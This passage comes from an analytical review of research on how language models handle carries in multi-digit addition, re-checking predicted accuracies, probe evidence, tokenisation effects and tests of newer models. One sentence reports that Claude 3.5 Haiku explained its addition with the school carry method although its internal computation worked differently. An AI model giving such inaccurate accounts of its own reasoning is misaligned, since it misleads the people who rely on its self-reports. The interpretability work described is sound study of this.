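A rule that ignores the units treats a cascade and its control alike, so its accuracies on the two sets should add up to about 100%. The totals are 148% for Mistral, 167% for Gemma-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues did not match the cascades and controls pair by pair, but with 100 sums in each set, chance could hardly produce an excess of 43 points or more.

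The excess over 100% is also a rough measure of how often a model uses the units. If each model works out the carry correctly in some of these sums and guesses in the rest, Mistral works it out in 48% of them and Gemma-2-9B in 74%, regardless of how often they guess a carry. The later version attributes Gemma-2-9B's 94% on cascades to a tendency to write a carry when unsure, but with that tendency alone it would score about 6% on the controls, and it scored 80%.

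When a model wrongly writes 3 as the first digit of 246 + 155 (which is 401), it tends to answer 391 rather than 301. This fits the shortcut described earlier, in which a model infers later digits from the leading one. A leading 3 means that the tens received no carry, so the tens digit must be 9. But when a model wrongly starts its answer to 256 + 142 (which is 398) with 4, it tends to write 400, while the shortcut would give 408. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the models instead produce later digits that reduce the numerical error.

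### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also calculate how often the one-column rule should get the hundreds digit right in random sums. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, which makes 19 possible sums. The rule is certain for 18 of them and guesses for one, so they predict

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

This treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Under uniform sampling, however, the tens sum to 9 in 10% of cases, not one in 19, and the prediction becomes

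0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

All the test sums had totals below 1000, which raises the 10% only to 10.1%. The next table gives the measured accuracies on 5,000 sums, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

| Model | No solved example | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, first version | 94.60% | 97.46% |
| Gemma-7B, first version | 97.12% | 98.04% |
| Mistral-7B, later version | 94.00% | 96.20% |
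| Gemma-2-2B | 92.20% | 94.60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.80% | 99.20% |

The first version says its four results, which range from 94.6% to 98.0%, correspond "almost exactly" to 97.4%. Two of them are within 0.3 points of that figure. Only Mistral's 94.60% is close to the corrected figure of 95%, and the other three are 2 to 3 points too high. Sampling error on 5,000 sums is only about 0.6 points, so the close match came largely from the wrong weighting.

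The correction also matters because Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on performance in the abstract of their published paper. For these sums, the best rule that ignores the units digits would never assume a carry when the tens digits sum to 9, and would score about 96.1%. Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B exceed this score when given no solved example, and Gemma-2-9B also exceeds the original 97.4%.

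Mistral's 94.60% does not clearly support the rule either. Its error rates on the cascades and controls would produce wrong hundreds digits in about 2.7% of random sums, which is half of its 5.4% error rate. The other half must come from sums where one column of lookahead is enough, yet Mistral got no hundreds digits wrong in the other three sets. Those sets may have left out a type of sum that Mistral tends to get wrong, possibly sums in which the units and the tens each produce a carry, such as 247 + 285. None of the five descriptions clearly covers these sums.

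### Sums of four numbers

In 30% of random sums of four numbers, the digits in the next column to the right are not enough to determine the carry, as calculated earlier, compared with 10% for two numbers. For example, if the tens digits add up to 28, the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units.

Baeumel and colleagues predict that the one-column rule would get 87.8% of first digits right, again treating all possible sums as equally likely. Weighting the sums correctly gives 85% for an unrestricted column.

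The models got much worse as the number of operands grew. Baeumel and colleagues found that, when given no solved example, Mistral got 93.4% of two-number sums entirely right but only 41.7% of four-number sums, while Gemma-7B fell from 96.5% to 37.6%. A short lookahead can explain only part of this drop. In the four-number sums, Mistral got the units digit right 64% of the time and Gemma-7B 58%, even though no carry enters that digit. Some of these errors may follow from a wrong digit earlier in the answer, but many probably come from difficulty adding four digits at all.

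### What the probes and the circuit establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular quantity from a model's internal state. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each digit of the answer just before the model writes the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma-7B, the probes for the units digit stayed below 24% accuracy at every layer, while those for the tens digit did notably better. The researchers conclude that the models disregard the units at that point.

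The 24% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model needs only the carry from the units, not the units digit of the answer. Suppose a model's internal state contained this carry perfectly and nothing else about the units. If there is a carry, the most common units digit in the answer is 0, which 9 of the 45 possible digit pairs produce. If there is no carry, the most common is 9, which 10 of the 55 pairs produce. A probe that guessed 0 when there was a carry and 9 when there wasn't would be right for 19 of the 100 pairs. An accuracy of up to 24% is therefore compatible with a model that always has the carry available.

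A probe for the carry itself would be a better test. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) uses probes that detect whether the units, tens or hundreds of a three-digit sum produce a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, describes internal states that group first by answer digit and then, within each group, by incoming carry. To test lookahead, researchers would need to apply such measurements to sums in which the next column alone doesn't determine the carry.

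The later version of the lookahead paper adds an experiment on Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues started with neurons that earlier work had linked to the tens digit of the answer. They then used activation patching, copying internal values from the model's runs on sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits produce a carry, into its run on 347 + 231 = 578, where they do not.

Over 200 such tests, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. This is good causal evidence that these neurons transmit information about a direct carry from the tens. But the example contains no cascade, so the experiment doesn't show that this is the only carry information that reaches the hundreds digit. Patching between 256 + 142 and 256 + 145, which differ only in the units, would test that. Gemma-2-9B's scores on cascades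 and controls suggest that some information from the units also reaches the hundreds digit.

Mistral-7B also appears to handle longer carries. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025) describes attention heads that process carries of different lengths, and attributes failures on long sums to these heads not attending to the whole sequence. An intervention during inference raised the model's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. Heads of this kind are hard to reconcile with a strict one-column limit, so the models more likely can follow carries past the next column, but not reliably.

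### How three-digit tokens move the problem

Llama-3 usually stores three digits in one token, so it reads 147 + 255 as two number tokens and writes 402 as one. It therefore doesn't have to output the hundreds digit before computing the other two. It got at least 99% of the answers right in the five sets of three-digit sums, including every cascade and every control. Probes recovered all three digits of the answer from its internal state.

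With six-digit numbers, the problem reappears between tokens. Llama-3 writes the answer to 111382 + 111634 = 223016 as 223 followed by 016. To get the first token right, it must compute whether 382 + 634 reaches 1000. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so this depends on the carry from the tens.

A model that added each three-digit group exactly would handle these sums correctly, because the next group alone determines the carry. The carry would be uncertain only if that group summed to exactly 999, which happens once in 1,000 random cases. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit nevertheless dropped sharply on these sums. Larger tokens therefore don't guarantee a longer lookahead across token boundaries.

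The later version reports the same test for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model. The model got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without a carry, 67% of those with a direct carry from the hundreds, and 48% of those where a carry passed through the hundreds. This order is consistent with a short lookahead. However, the model got the highest digit right only 70% of the time even without carries, so a short lookahead can't explain all its errors. The test also has no matched controls such as 111342 + 111634 = 222976, and a bias towards answers without a carry would cause a similar drop.

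Token boundaries can cause errors unrelated to carries. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 was more accurate on long numbers when their length was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a token of one or two digits. Many of GPT-5's errors were misalignments, in which the answer begins like the sum of the two numbers with one shifted sideways.

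When digits are grouped from the left, a carry out of the top column can also shift the token boundaries in the answer. In 777778 + 222222 = 1000000, the tokeniser would split the two addends into 777, 778 and 222, 222, but the answer into 100, 000 and 0. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so shorter tokens are not a simple fix.

### Lookup and rough magnitude in Claude 3.5 Haiku

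All the explanations so far assume that a model adds column by column. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a different method in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, traced which of the approximation's features influenced the answer, and tested many of their explanations by changing features in the original model.

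"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path makes a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other works like a memorised table for single digits and gives a last digit of 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method gets the tens digit right without a separate carry signal, as long as the rough estimate is within 5 of the true total. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method, including the carried 1.

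Lindsey and colleagues also found the table feature for 6 and 9 in texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal citation, 1995, from the volume number and the year before the journal's founding. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result is strong evidence that the feature affects the last digit, but the experiment doesn't test how the model handles carries.

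"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses the example 36 + 59, which has no cascade because the tens digits sum to 8, so the carry from the ones stops there. Its charts of feature activity cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Of these, 450 pairs, such as 45 + 55, contain a cascade of depth 1, the deepest possible with two-digit numbers. The paper gives no separate results for those pairs.

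For longer numbers, a method of this kind would need a very precise estimate. To choose between 99990 and 100000 for 77778 + 22222, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total of 100,000. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same method on such sums is unknown. (The method may still be relevant to the smaller models: 391 for 246 + 155 has the right last digit and is only 10 too low.)

### Tests of newer models

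The most detailed recent test is by Bie and colleagues at Google. They drew 100 pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write just the sum. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. They don't report the models' reasoning settings, so some models may have worked through the sum internally before answering.

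Many errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors. In these errors, the first wrong digit is 1 too high when the column to its right totals 9, including any incoming carry, or 1 too low when that total is 10. Close carry errors made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while misalignment was more common for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A close carry error can occur without a cascade. A column can total 10 because its digits sum to 9 and a carry arrives, or because they sum to 10 and no carry arrives. A total of 9 can come from digits that sum to 9 without a carry, or from digits that sum to 8 with one. By direct calculation, about 19% of columns in random sums total 9 or 10, and in nearly half of these the digits sum to 8 or 10. A model that read the next column exactly would make no mistakes in those cases. Sorting the errors by digit sum would therefore show whether they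 come from a short lookahead or from imprecise addition within a column.

Bie and colleagues also compared the errors with a simple model in which each close carry fails independently with the same probability. For sums with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, the fit was often good, especially for Gemma 3 27B. If independence held everywhere, a cascade through six columns would be no harder than six close carries scattered across the number. With a fixed lookahead, errors would instead become much more common beyond a certain cascade depth.

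The random test sums contain too few long cascades to settle this. Among the 10,000 sums given to each model, we would expect about 214 cascades of depth 3 or more, 21 of depth 4 or more, and 2 of depth 5 or more. The paper doesn't report accuracy by depth.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested addition in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. One of its examples, 9999 + 0001 = 10000, is a cascade of depth 3, but the paper groups its results only by the length of the numbers.

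Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution as a separate condition. Its accuracy stayed much higher because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It still made some errors when it didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly. Python handles long carries without difficulty, so this condition mainly tests whether the model uses the tool and copies the result correctly.

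Writing out the working also changes the task, because a model that starts from the units digit doesn't have to look ahead for carries, though it can still misread or miscopy a digit. Neither study reports a separate test of written-out working on long cascades.

No published test of 2025 or 2026 models appears to report accuracy by cascade depth, whether for direct answers, written-out working or tool use. The models in these two studies now have successors, so the results don't support any claim about how current models handle long carries.
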